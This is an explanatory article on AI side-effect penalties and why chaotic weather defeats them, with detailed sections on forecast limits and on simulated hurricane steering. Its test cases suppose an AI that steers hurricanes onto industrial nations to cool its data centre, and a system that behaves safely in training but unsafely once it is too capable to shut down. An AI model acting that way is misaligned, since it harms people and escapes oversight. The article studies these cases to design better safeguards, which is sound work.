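# How side-effect penalties should treat consequences only a superhuman predictor can foresee

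## What is a side-effect penalty, and why is chaotic weather a problem for it?

A side-effect penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI system's objective in proportion to how much the system changes the world beyond what its task requires. Researchers also call it an impact measure or an impact regularizer. The idea comes from AI safety, and it is appealing because nobody has managed to write down everything people value, but "change as little as you can" looks like an instruction somebody could write. *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the hope that avoiding side effects has "a simple core" that a machine could learn from a manageable amount of training.

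Weather makes side-effect penalties less simple. The atmosphere is chaotic, so almost any action changes the later weather, including which towns storms hit. People attribute these changes to luck because nobody can foresee them. A very capable AI might foresee some of them, and could then choose its actions based on the storms that would follow.

### The vase in the robot's path

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over without any malfunction. Going round the vase takes slightly longer, and the objective doesn't include the vase, so even a tiny saving of time outweighs it.

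The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or gouge the wall, and a list of forbidden damage will always omit something. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalizing change in general. Side effects are similar across very different jobs (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so one remedy might work for many tasks. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly to their liking, and a disruption is more likely to spoil that arrangement than improve it.

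The penalty is meant to discourage large effects that are not absolutely necessary for the system's objective, as the podcast AXRP (2021) described it when introducing an interview with the researcher Victoria Krakovna. A robot baker, for example, must still be allowed to grind wheat, even though grinding can't be undone. A penalty that prevented this would make the robot very safe but useless as a baker.

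### The formula

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the general form as

U = u − μR

Here U is the total that the AI maximizes, and u is the task score, such as the number of boxes moved, spam emails filtered or cancer cells killed. R measures how much the AI changes the world. The weight μ is the amount of task score subtracted for each unit of change.

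Armstrong and Levinstein capped u but not R, and they wanted scores near the cap to be fairly easy to reach. Without the cap, an AI could always find a gain in u large enough to outweigh an enormous R.

R needs a baseline, a course of events to compare the AI's effects against. The state of the world when the AI starts work is an obvious choice but a poor one, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, because the world changes by itself, and the AI would resist natural changes and other people's actions as well as its own. A better candidate is the world in which the AI does nothing, although doing nothing can be drastic for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Armstrong and Levinstein used the world in which the AI was never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined sending the start signal through a wire exposed to an unstable gas that has a tiny chance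 of blocking the signal. Some baselines also give an AI a reason to cancel its own effects, including the ones people wanted.

The weight μ is hard to set. Armstrong and Levinstein thought it unsafe to start with a huge μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI begins to do useful work. A designer could lower μ through a million harmless settings and find the next one dangerous, either because that step skipped the useful range or because no useful range exists.

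The AI calculates R in advance from its own model of the world, rather than measuring the effects afterwards. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, accordingly divides the design problem into choosing a baseline, a measure of difference, and a model to predict what an act will do. It discusses the weather under the choice of model.

### What chaos does, and what it leaves alone

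In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they change the whole outcome, even without any randomness. Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* recounts how Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, came upon the effect while typing numbers from a printout into a forecasting program. The printout had shortened the figures, for instance from .506127 to .506. That error of about one part in four thousand made the new forecast dramatically different from the old one.

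The paths of air molecules are extremely sensitive to small disturbances. Teaching notes from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory cite a textbook exercise in which the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the universe is enough to send the molecules in a volume of air along completely different paths after about 60 collisions each. At room temperature, that takes far less than a millionth of a second.

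Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because molecular friction wipes out such a small disturbance. If they are right, the very smallest acts may not affect the weather. The problem for side-effect penalties would remain, because it needs only far larger disturbances, such as the heat a data centre gives off day and night. How long a disturbance takes to grow, and how far ahead anyone could follow it, are questions for weather science.

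Chaos is also limited in another way, since small disturbances rearrange the weather without changing its long-run pattern. According to the PPPL notes, butterflies cannot make it snow in New York in July, but they can make it rain on six days that month instead of seven, or on the 28th instead of the 30th. Lorenz made a similar point in a 1972 lecture, according to the summary *Predictability* (2022). He argued that a wing-flap able to set off a tornado is equally able to prevent one, and proposed that over the years such disturbances make tornadoes neither more nor less frequent.

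This weakens one reason for penalizing change. Somebody put the vase where it stood and would mind if it broke, whereas nobody arranged next September's storms. If a machine blindly replaces those storms with another set drawn from the same climate, some people lose and others gain, and there is no reason to expect the new set to be worse.

### When every act scores the same

The most literal way to define R is as physical difference, the total distance between where each atom ends up and where it would have been on the baseline. Arbital considers a measure of roughly this kind. It works well in a room with a box and a vase but fails in the open air.

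Suppose the AI does something small, such as switching on a fan. At first, the atmosphere is almost identical to what it would have been without the fan. The difference grows until the two atmospheres are no more alike than two unrelated days from the same season. It then stops growing, because two atmospheres under one climate can hardly differ more than that. Armstrong and Levinstein set no upper limit on R, but this limit on how much the atmospheres can differ creates one. Switching on a fan is enough to reach it, and so is running a lawnmower or carrying out a deliberate scheme to rearrange the storms of the Atlantic.

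If every act has the same maximum penalty, Rmax, then an act with task score u has a total of u − μRmax. Subtracting the same amount from every act's score does not change their order, so the AI chooses the act with the highest task score, as it would with no penalty. Arbital describes the resulting attitude as permissiveness, meaning that if the air will be disturbed whatever the AI does, the AI might as well move it somewhere useful.

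In the online discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan traced the effects of turning on a computer that does important work. Its heat moves the air, which changes the later weather. As a result, people do things at different times, meet different people and have different children. In the same discussion, Krakovna concluded that no action is low-impact if one takes such effects literally.

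A designer could easily miss this during testing, because R comes from the AI's own model. An early system may represent its surroundings as a few objects with a few causal links between them. In that model most acts affect very little, so the penalty separates plans with few side effects from plans with many, and the tests go well. Once a later version has learned about air, every plan it considers gets the maximum penalty, even though the formula hasn't changed. Arbital calls this a treacherous context change, in which a system is safe in training but unsafe in use. The change may come only after the AI has become too intelligent for anyone to shut it down.

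Neural networks trained on decades of past weather now forecast at least as well as the best physics-based models, but they handle tiny disturbances badly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines 50 forecasts from each of four recent models, all starting from the same day in June 2021. Differences between the forecasts spread to larger scales, as they should, but the models poorly reproduced the early burst of growth at small scales.

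In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the gap to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested four versions of a model called Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 24, six, three and one hours. In the 24-hour version, a tiny disturbance grows slowly and is still orders of magnitude below its full size after three days. In the one-hour version, it grows rapidly, almost as it does in a physics-based model. An AI that calculated R over those three days would therefore rate a small act as nearly harmless if it used the 24-hour version and highly disruptive if it used the one-hour version.

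The parallel is imperfect because the coarse models are chaotic too, so the differences still arise, only later. The finer, one-hour version was also a much worse forecaster, with useful skill for 2.0 days against 9.3, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues stop short of calling its behaviour the true butterfly effect. But the experiment shows that the size a machine calculates for an act's consequences can depend heavily on what its model leaves out.

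### The data centre and the hurricanes

Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* collects situations for checking whether a penalty produces the behaviour people want. In the two based on the weather problem, an AI has to cool a data centre on a planet with chaotic weather.

In the easier case, the AI can do nothing, cool the data centre normally, or bring on a new ice age. The ice age cools the data centre more efficiently and disturbs the positions and momenta of air molecules no more than normal cooling does. A penalty on molecular differences therefore won't make the AI choose normal cooling, which is what people want. A small fix is to compare averages over whole regions instead of individual molecules, since normal cooling leaves those averages roughly unchanged and an ice age does not. This is coarse-graining, which means treating worlds as the same when they agree on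 a chosen list of large-scale variables.

That repair does not work in the hurricane case. The options again include doing nothing and cooling the data centre normally, which causes a few hurricanes and prevents a few others. The third option is to send hurricanes at the industrial nations, wrecking their capacity to emit greenhouse gases, which keeps the planet cooler and the data centre easier to cool. The total number of hurricanes is roughly the same under all three options, so counting them does not distinguish the options. Adding each hurricane's landing place to the list of variables does not solve the problem either, because normal cooling changes the landing places too.

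An example with invented numbers shows how badly a purely physical penalty works here. The baseline is the world in which the AI does nothing, the maximum of R is 1, and the attack on industry gets a slightly better task score than ordinary cooling.

| Option | Task score u | Physical change R | U when μ = 0.5 | U when μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cool normally | 0.90 | 1 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
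| Aim the hurricanes | 0.95 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

The AI aims the hurricanes at the lower weight and does nothing at the higher one. No weight makes it cool the building normally, because aiming the hurricanes always scores 0.05 higher. Armstrong and Levinstein feared this kind of sudden jump, with no useful range of weights in between. If the baseline is instead the world in which nobody switched the AI on, the AI aims the hurricanes at every weight, because even an idling computer warms the air and so doing nothing also scores an R of 1.

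Filan's example has the hurricanes from normal cooling strike uninhabited land of low economic value, which makes the case slightly milder than it needs to be. A random reshuffle of hurricanes would hit some towns and spare others, but most people would still call normal cooling acceptable and the attack monstrous.

If the AI can't predict the weather any better than people can, that judgement is easy to explain. Normal cooling barely changes each town's chance of a hurricane, while aiming deliberately raises it for some towns. But an AI with enough foresight to aim well can also predict where the storms will go if it cools the building normally. It might even predict that starting the pumps on Tuesday will flood one port and starting them on Wednesday will flood another. Krakovna recognised the dilemma this creates for the designer. If the penalty counts such effects, no act is low-impact,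 but if it exempts them, the AI may have an incentive to cause them deliberately. This leaves open what should make the penalty larger for the attack than for normal cooling, since both move the same amount of air and the AI can predict which towns each will hit.

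## How far ahead can the weather be foreseen, even in principle?

The hurricane case assumes an AI that can tell which towns the storms will hit under each plan. How far ahead it could do this depends on two limits. The practical predictability limit is how far ahead present instruments and models can forecast with skill, which is nine or ten days for a single forecast of the large-scale weather. Better instruments and models can extend this limit, but not past the intrinsic predictability limit, which is how far ahead any forecaster could predict with even the slightest error in its starting data. Most estimates put the intrinsic limit at two to three weeks, although two researchers at the University of Washington have argued for more than a month.

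### Two claims called the butterfly effect

People use the name "butterfly effect" for two claims, both from Edward Lorenz. Only one of them implies that an intrinsic limit exists.

In 1963 Lorenz published a model of three equations in which nearly identical starting states separate exponentially. If the starting error is δ₀ and errors grow at rate λ, the error after time t is

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

A forecast stays useful until its error reaches some tolerance Δ, so it lasts for

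T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Forecast range grows only logarithmically as the starting error shrinks. If errors double every day, halving the starting error extends the forecast by one day, and cutting it a thousandfold extends it by about ten. But each further halving always adds another day. As Palmer (2024) points out in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, a forecaster in the 1963 model can see as far ahead as it likes by making the starting error small enough.

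Lorenz's 1969 paper made a much stronger claim about fluids that move on many scales at once. It claimed that two states differing by a small error will become as different as two states picked at random within a finite time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". According to Palmer, Lorenz's 1972 lecture on the butterfly and the tornado informally described this result, although popular accounts usually link the butterfly to the 1963 model.

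The 1969 claim rests on the fact that small motions change faster than large ones. Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of a large low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds sooner still. A forecaster who measures ever smaller motions therefore removes errors that would have taken less and less time to grow.

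Palmer illustrates this with a forecasting model that divides the air into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose it forecasts well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes confines the errors to smaller motions, and if errors there grow twice as fast, the model forecasts well for another three and a half days. The next halving adds half as many days as the first, and so on. Even an infinite number of halvings would bring the total to only 14 days.

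### Adding up the eddies

Palmer chose the factor of one half as an example. The true factor depends on the energy spectrum, which is how the air's kinetic energy divides among eddies of different sizes. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) set out the calculation in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* and credit it to the meteorologist Douglas Lilly.

An eddy of size ℓ in which the air moves at speed u takes about τ = ℓ/u to turn over. Lilly assumes that an error in eddies of one size takes about one turnover time to spread to eddies twice as large. The forecast horizon is then the sum of the turnover times, from the smallest eddies that contain the error up to the largest eddies.

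To find the turnover times, let k = 1/ℓ, so that small eddies have a large k, and suppose that the energy spectrum is E(k) ∝ k^(−p). Eddies of about size 1/k hold energy of about kE(k). Energy goes as the square of speed, so u ∝ k^((1−p)/2), and

τ = 1/(ku) ∝ k^((p−3)/2)

Three-dimensional turbulence has p = 5/3, or a slope of −5/3. The formula then gives τ ∝ k^(−2/3), and halving the size of an eddy multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the largest eddies turn over in time T₀, the horizon is

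T = T₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = T₀/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T₀

The sum converges, so the horizon is finite even if the error starts in infinitely small eddies.

When p = 3 (a slope of −3), the exponent is zero, so eddies of every size take equally long to turn over. The sum becomes T₀(1 + 1 + 1 + …), which grows without limit. Each halving of the smallest measured eddy's size adds another T₀, just as each improvement adds a fixed amount of time in the 1963 model.

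| Size of the largest eddies, relative to those where the error starts | Horizon with slope −5/3 | Horizon with slope −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 T₀ | 2 T₀ |
| 8 times | 2.3 T₀ | 4 T₀ |
| About 1,000 times | 2.7 T₀ | 11 T₀ |
| About 1,000,000 times | 2.7 T₀ | 21 T₀ |

The atmosphere has both slopes. Selz and Craig report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that the observed spectrum is steep at large scales, with a slope near −3, and flattens to −5/3 below about 400 kilometres. By Lilly's argument, an error in the smallest eddies should spread quickly to scales of 400 kilometres and then more slowly, taking about the same time for each further doubling in scale. Only about five doublings separate 400 kilometres from the size of the planet, so the total time is finite.

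Simulations show much the same sequence. Selz and Craig describe tiny errors growing first in storm clouds, where they make the whole cloud pattern unrecognizable within 6 to 12 hours. Waves and the outflow from cloud tops then spread the errors outward. After about two days, the errors settle into doubling steadily, roughly once a day, and after about two weeks they have reached the largest weather patterns.

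Friction smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre. Below that size errors grow exponentially again, so in principle a forecaster could again extend the forecast by improving the measurements, but the gain would be too small to be useful. For a wind of ten metres a second and turbulence a kilometre across, the growth rate that Valadão and colleagues give implies that each tenfold cut in the starting error would add about seven thousandths of a second.

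Measuring the starting state more accurately stops helping once the error is as small as the random jostling of molecules. Valadão and colleagues ran a simplified model of turbulence twice from the same starting state, changing only the random thermal noise, and the two runs still separated and then diverged at the usual rate. To forecast further ahead, a forecaster would have to know the motion of every molecule.

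Pielke and colleagues object that friction wipes out a disturbance as small as a wing-flap. In the same simplified model, a disturbance smaller than the smallest eddies did shrink at first, by several orders of magnitude in some runs, but what remained later grew. Valadão and colleagues conclude that a literal butterfly effect is possible in theory, although friction may shrink the disturbance until nobody could tell it from thermal noise.

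None of this is a proof. When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have the property Lorenz proposed. Estimates of the intrinsic limit in days come from simulations.

### Where the two weeks came from

The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere. Extrapolating from that rate gave a limit of about two weeks. Lorenz's 1969 model could not have settled the number because it left out friction and the process by which temperature contrasts feed large storms, a weakness Lorenz later acknowledged.

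Much better models have changed the figure surprisingly little. In a twin experiment, researchers run one model twice from almost identical states and measure how long the runs take to become unrelated. Vonich and Hakim cite twin experiments, using models fine enough to represent storm clouds, that gave limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Another study found that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend forecast skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Averaging an ensemble (many forecasts run from slightly different starting states) cancels some of the random error and extends skill to about 23 days.

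Selz and Craig got a shorter limit, 12 to 13 days, partly because they measured only until the differences reached a quarter of their maximum. These estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about when a forecast becomes useless. The limit also varies with the weather, since some starting states are much more predictable than others. Physics World reports a maximum far outside this range, around 129 days, from scientists at the University of Miami and a research institute linked to the US weather agency NOAA.

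Sidik (2023) explains in *AI meets its match* that errors in measuring the atmosphere are still so large that the butterfly effect of 1969 hardly matters by comparison, so it is not what limits today's forecasts to nine or ten days. Selz and Craig estimate that the effect would take over once the starting error fell to about a tenth of today's. Until then, the atmosphere behaves like the 1963 model, and each improvement in measurement adds a fixed amount of time to the forecast. After that, the gains shrink towards nothing. Anyone who could measure the air much better than people do now could therefore forecast several days further ahead. Intelligence alone may not be enough, because even a brilliant forecaster starts from the wrong state if the measurements are poor.

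### A month of skill, found with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim claim that the weather can be foreseen far more than several days ahead. Their method uses GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, and requires already knowing how the weather turned out.

They ran GraphCast from a reconstruction of the weather on a day in 2020 and compared its forecast with what actually happened. They then worked backwards through the network to calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would have altered the total error. They adjusted all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduced the error and ran the forecast again, repeating this up to 100 times. They fitted the first two days this way, then extended the fit by three days at a time.

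They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of the year, fitting 14 days of weather each time. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates they extended the fit to 32 days, which required more precise arithmetic because the adjustments had become so fine. Those forecasts had about as much error on day 15 as ordinary GraphCast forecasts have on day five. They stayed at the level of skill that forecasters usually count as useful for 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days.

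These were hindcasts, forecasts of weather that had already happened, and the fitting used the same weather that was later used to score them. The result shows that GraphCast can follow a month of real weather from some starting state. Nobody could have identified that state on the day, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone ever will. Voosen (2025), in *30-day forecast?*, also reported that other experts were cautious.

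Still, the fit is not trivial, because the starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to reproduce. The changes to the starting state were about as large as the errors expected in such a reconstruction. On average, they strengthened the circulation that lifts air near the equator and lowers it in the subtropics. Weather-balloon data suggest the reconstruction makes this circulation too weak, which is some evidence that the method was correcting real mistakes.

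If the new starting states were closer to the true state of the air, they should improve other models' forecasts too. Vonich and Hakim tested this by feeding them to Pangu-Weather, the AI model with four time steps described earlier. At day four the error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some of the forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which put the new starting states at a slight disadvantage. Even so, much of the improvement in GraphCast evidently came from changes that cancelled that model's own errors.

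The month of skill may apply only to part of the weather. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) contains a mathematical argument that the two-week limit applies to predicting the whole state of the atmosphere, and that patterns in which errors grow slowly can stay predictable for longer. The fitting may have found those slow patterns. If the argument is right, other AI models should give similar results, but so far only GraphCast has.

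Vonich and Hakim have since become less sure themselves. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), they reversed the experiment for 36 dates in 2017, leaving the starting state alone and making small adjustments to GraphCast instead, with a separate set for each date. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, against 79% when they adjusted only the starting state. If adjusting the model works almost as well as adjusting the starting state, a large improvement can't show that the starting state caused the error.

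They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. GraphCast's gain from the new starting states dropped from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. So some of the correction seems to be about the atmosphere, but much less than the first results suggested. When they allowed a fresh adjustment to the model for every day of the forecast, the error fell by 87%, and they suspected they were now partly memorizing the answer. They write that this makes them less certain that the 30-day result reveals a longer intrinsic limit, and they ask where "meaningful shadowing" ends and overfitting begins.

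### Do AI weather models leave out the butterfly?

Another reason to doubt a limit measured with GraphCast is that AI weather models may lack the process that makes the prediction horizon finite. If they do, following the weather for a month in one of them is little evidence that the real atmosphere can be predicted that far ahead.

Selz and Craig tested six AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, against a physics-based model called ICON. They ran each from five starting states that differed by only a thousandth of today's usual uncertainty. In the highest-resolution version of ICON, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and another AI model, Aurora, showed no such rapid growth. They behaved like Lorenz's 1963 model, in which better starting data can extend the forecast indefinitely.

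The other four AI models did show some early error growth, and GraphCast had an apparent predictability limit of 15 to 17 days. But the growth had little to do with rain clouds, where it should begin. Selz and Craig traced it to rounding errors and other numerical noise. In two of the models, it vanished when they ran the calculation on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. They conclude that physics-based models are more reliable on this question.

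Chen and colleagues extended the test to four AI models designed to produce ensembles. Three are of little use for studying the early burst, because at a scale of about 400 kilometres their forecasts already differed as much as they could when the test began. The fourth, NeuralGCM, started with a spread less than a tenth as large. That spread should have grown rapidly, but it shrank for the first few hours and then levelled off.

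Vonich and Hakim reply that GraphCast followed the real atmosphere, not a copy of itself. If small errors always ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting state should have given a useful forecast a month ahead. They suggest that small-scale errors may only weakly affect the large scales. If so, an AI model loses little by leaving out the early burst of error growth.

An experiment by Hassanzadeh and colleagues bears on this reply. They used a simplified system in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They knew the system's exact equations, so they could compare every network with the true system. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, but its errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the true system. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the fast error growth,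 but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

In that system at least, leaving out the butterfly effect improved a network's forecasts but made it much less reliable for estimating how far ahead forecasts could reach. The same may well be true of GraphCast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more cautious, because physics-based models also have flaws and disagreeing with one doesn't prove an AI model wrong. But for now the case for a limit beyond three weeks depends on hindsight and on a kind of model that handles small errors badly, so two to three weeks remains the better estimate.

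### What AI weather models forecast well

*Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now rival physics-based models in probabilistic forecasts up to about a month ahead. The AI models can do worse on record-breaking extremes unlike anything in their training data.

AI weather models forecast the paths of hurricanes and typhoons better than their intensity. Beucler and colleagues compared forecasts of Typhoon Saola, a 2023 storm, and found the predicted paths broadly realistic for the first few days, but the AI models forecast the storm's intensity poorly. The data used to train these models already understate the strength of such storms. Adding a small model recovered much of the lost skill.

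### Three ranges of lead time

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares chess, at which machines long ago overtook people, with pinball, in which nobody can plan a shot that involves more than a few bounces. It groups weather more than ten days ahead with pinball. Ten days seems too early a limit, because it is roughly as far ahead as people can forecast with their own instruments and models, and the evidence doesn't rule out a better forecaster seeing further.

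People can foresee large-scale weather up to about ten days ahead, but they get less warning of details such as where the heaviest rain will fall. An AI that foresees a flood within that time may know no more than the local weather service.

Between about ten days and two or three weeks ahead, only a better predictor could foresee particular weather systems, and it would need much better measurements than people have now. If Vonich and Hakim's first reading is right, this range extends to about a month. That extension would cover only the broad weather pattern, because they used a version of GraphCast whose grid points are roughly 100 kilometres apart, which is too coarse to show which of two neighbouring ports will flood.

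In this middle range, a forecaster may know what weather is coming without knowing how its own act will change it. The disturbance from the act and the errors in the forecaster's data grow by the same process. If the disturbance starts smaller than the errors, the errors will usually ruin the forecast of a storm before the disturbance has grown enough to move the storm. Better measurements therefore let the forecaster predict the effects of smaller acts, as well as the weather further ahead. The breeze from a fan will probably stay smaller than any realistic measurement error, but the heat from a large data centre might not.

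Nobody could foresee a particular storm more than two or three weeks ahead, or perhaps a month. A forecaster can still know the odds of a storm, which depend on the season and on slow changes in the ocean. But an AI deciding whether to start its pumps on Tuesday or Wednesday could not tell which port would flood a season later as a result.

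## Can a better forecaster also steer the weather?

In principle, a better forecaster can steer the weather as far ahead as it can forecast the effects of its own acts. Weather is hard to predict because it is sensitive to small changes, so a small push at the right moment can decide which way a storm goes. A good enough forecaster can work out which push to make. Researchers have redirected hurricanes this way in computer models, but nobody has done it to a real storm, and the simulated pushes were mostly far larger than people could deliver.

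### How early to push

The tent map is a textbook chaotic system in which a single number between 0 and 1 changes at every step. If the number is below one half, it doubles. Otherwise, it becomes twice its distance from 1. Either way, the gap between two nearby values doubles at every step.

*Routes to rare events with optimally timed perturbations* (Finkel, 2026) used the tent map to work out when to disturb a simulation so that it produces varied versions of a rare event. The event was a value in the top 1/512 of the range, and the disturbances were 1/16,384 in size. The best time was five steps before the event, because a disturbance doubles at each step and so grows to 1/512 in five. A later disturbance hardly changes the event, and an earlier one usually prevents it.

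Finkel wanted to estimate how often rare events occur, but the same arithmetic applies to steering. To move the outcome by a quarter of the range with the same push of 1/16,384, a forecaster must make it 12 steps ahead, because the push doubles at each step. Any error in the forecaster's starting data also doubles 12 times. To land within 1/512 of its target, the forecaster must know the starting value to about one part in two million, which is 128 times finer than the push itself.

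More generally, suppose a push of size δ has to move the outcome by a distance D, and the outcome has to land within w of the target. The starting error ε must then satisfy

ε/δ ≤ w/D

The growth rate cancels out because it multiplies the push and the measurement error equally. A forecaster that acts earlier can use a smaller push, but only if its measurements improve in proportion.

That rule covers a single push with no later corrections. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke started the study of chaos control in 1990 with a method that makes many small corrections instead. *Targeted Adaptive Chaos Control of Regimes and Eddy Strength* (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2025) describes this method. A chaotic system has repeating paths that it would follow forever if it were exactly on one, but the slightest error carries it away. The system keeps passing close to these paths. The controller waits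 for such a pass, then slightly changes one of the system's settings to guide it onto the path, and repeats this whenever the system drifts. The corrections stay small because the controller acts only when the system is already near the path.

When three bodies interact in space, their paths can become chaotic, or highly sensitive to small changes. According to RealClimate (2005), a website run by climate scientists, mission designers use this sensitivity to plan routes that take spacecraft great distances on little fuel. It helps that they can predict a spacecraft's path much further ahead than anyone can predict a storm's.

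### Keeping Lorenz's model on one wing

In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) worked with the three-equation model that Lorenz published in 1963. When plotted, the model's path forms two sets of loops shaped like a butterfly's wings, and it switches between them at irregular times. They tried to keep it on one wing. In their experiment, one run of the model stands in for nature, and a separate controller receives only noisy measurements of that run.

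The controller takes new measurements every eight time steps and runs three forecasts from slightly different starting states, reaching about four loops ahead. If all three forecasts stay on the wing, it does nothing. If one switches wings, the controller compares it with a forecast that stays and uses the difference to set the direction of a tiny push. It repeats the push at each step until the next measurements arrive.

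These pushes kept the model on the same wing at least 80% of the time, according to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022). Random pushes did not work. When the controller forecast further ahead, pushes smaller than 3% of the measurement error were enough.

In one run that Miyoshi and Sun illustrate, each push has size 0.05, while the controller's estimate of the state is typically off by 0.32. The control works, even though it seems to break the rule for a single push, because the target is a whole wing, which is easy to hit, and because fresh measurements keep correcting the controller's mistakes.

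Later experiments made the toy models a little more like weather. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) describes a controller that avoided extreme events in a system it could observe only partly and imperfectly. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2025) uses a simple model of the jet stream and its large eddies, with seasons and random noise. Its controller estimated the chance that the model was about to enter a dangerous state, and pushed the model only when that chance was high. This greatly reduced the most extreme eddies, though the controller acted on only 2.5% of the time steps.

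Those models have between three and a few dozen variables. Liu and colleagues think that searching a full model of the atmosphere for the best time, place and size of a push would take too much computation to be practical. Researchers who want to steer simulated storms have therefore looked for shortcuts.

### From Hoffman's proposal to Weather Jiu-Jitsu

In 1977, as a graduate student at MIT, the atmospheric scientist Ross Hoffman had the idea of controlling the weather through chaos, according to Time. In 2002 he proposed controlling the world's weather with a series of small, precisely calculated pushes.

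The first test used a simulation of Hurricane Iniki, which struck the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1992 and killed six people. In *Using 4D-VAR to Move a Simulated Tropical Cyclone in a Mesoscale Model*, Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner adapted a technique that forecasters use to find the starting state that best fits their observations. They replaced the observations with a target position for the storm, about 100 km further west after six hours. The computer then searched for the smallest change to the starting state that would put the storm there.

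Hoffman and colleagues' method succeeded in both cases they tried, and the gap between the original and altered tracks seemed to grow exponentially over the six hours. But the model was coarse, with grid points 40 km apart, and in one case it simulated Iniki's track poorly even without the changes. The calculated changes also spread far from the storm and included a broad area of warming to its west. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that steering cyclones would first require forecasting them accurately. According to *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), earlier cyclone experiments did not reliably find small pushes whose effects chaos would amplify.

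A group at Arizona State University has revived the idea under the name Weather Jiu-Jitsu, after the martial art that turns an opponent's strength against them. Past attempts to change hurricanes mostly aimed to weaken the storm. *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) instead proposes pushing the winds that carry it along. The group tested this in Aurora, an AI weather model. *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (Huang, 2026) describes in full the test on Hurricane Sandy, which made an unusual westward turn into New Jersey in 2012 and caused 233 deaths and $65 billion in damage.

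To choose where to push, Huang calculated how quickly neighbouring parcels of air would separate in the winds around the storm. If the distance between two parcels grows by at most a factor s over a time τ, the separation rate is

Λ = (1/τ) ln s

Huang set τ to two days and picked three Caribbean sites, 500 to 1,500 km from the storm, where Λ was among the highest. Neighbouring parcels at those sites would be roughly 20 to 25 times as far apart after two days.

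The push imitated an extreme form of cloud seeding. Crews seed clouds by releasing particles that make water freeze and fall, and the freezing gives off heat. Huang assumed that 60% of the available water vapour within 300 km of each site froze at once, which warmed the air by 13 to 21°C depending on height. Aurora then ran for seven days with no further changes.

| Push | Shift in Sandy's position after seven days |
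|---|---|
| Three chosen Caribbean sites | 361 km |
| Random Caribbean sites, average of five sets | 98 km |
| Chosen sites, radius cut from 300 to 100 km | 18 km |
| Chosen sites, near-realistic seeding strength | 9 km |
| Three Pacific sites, gentler warming over a wider area | 508 km |

For five days, the push at the chosen Caribbean sites seemed to have little effect, moving Sandy only 36 km from its original track. The storm then reached the region where it would either turn towards New Jersey or head out to sea. The 36 km shift was enough to change which path it took, and within two more days the gap was ten times as large.

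The Pacific sites were nearly 9,000 km from Sandy. Warming the air there by about 2.5°C set off waves in the jet stream, which took around 90 hours to reach the Atlantic. The separation rate did not help find these sites. Pacific sites that Huang chose by separation rate moved Sandy by only 100 km, less than the average of 168 km for a grid of 25 sites. Huang found the best location by trying all 25 in Aurora, and a fast forecaster can run many such trials and keep whichever change works.

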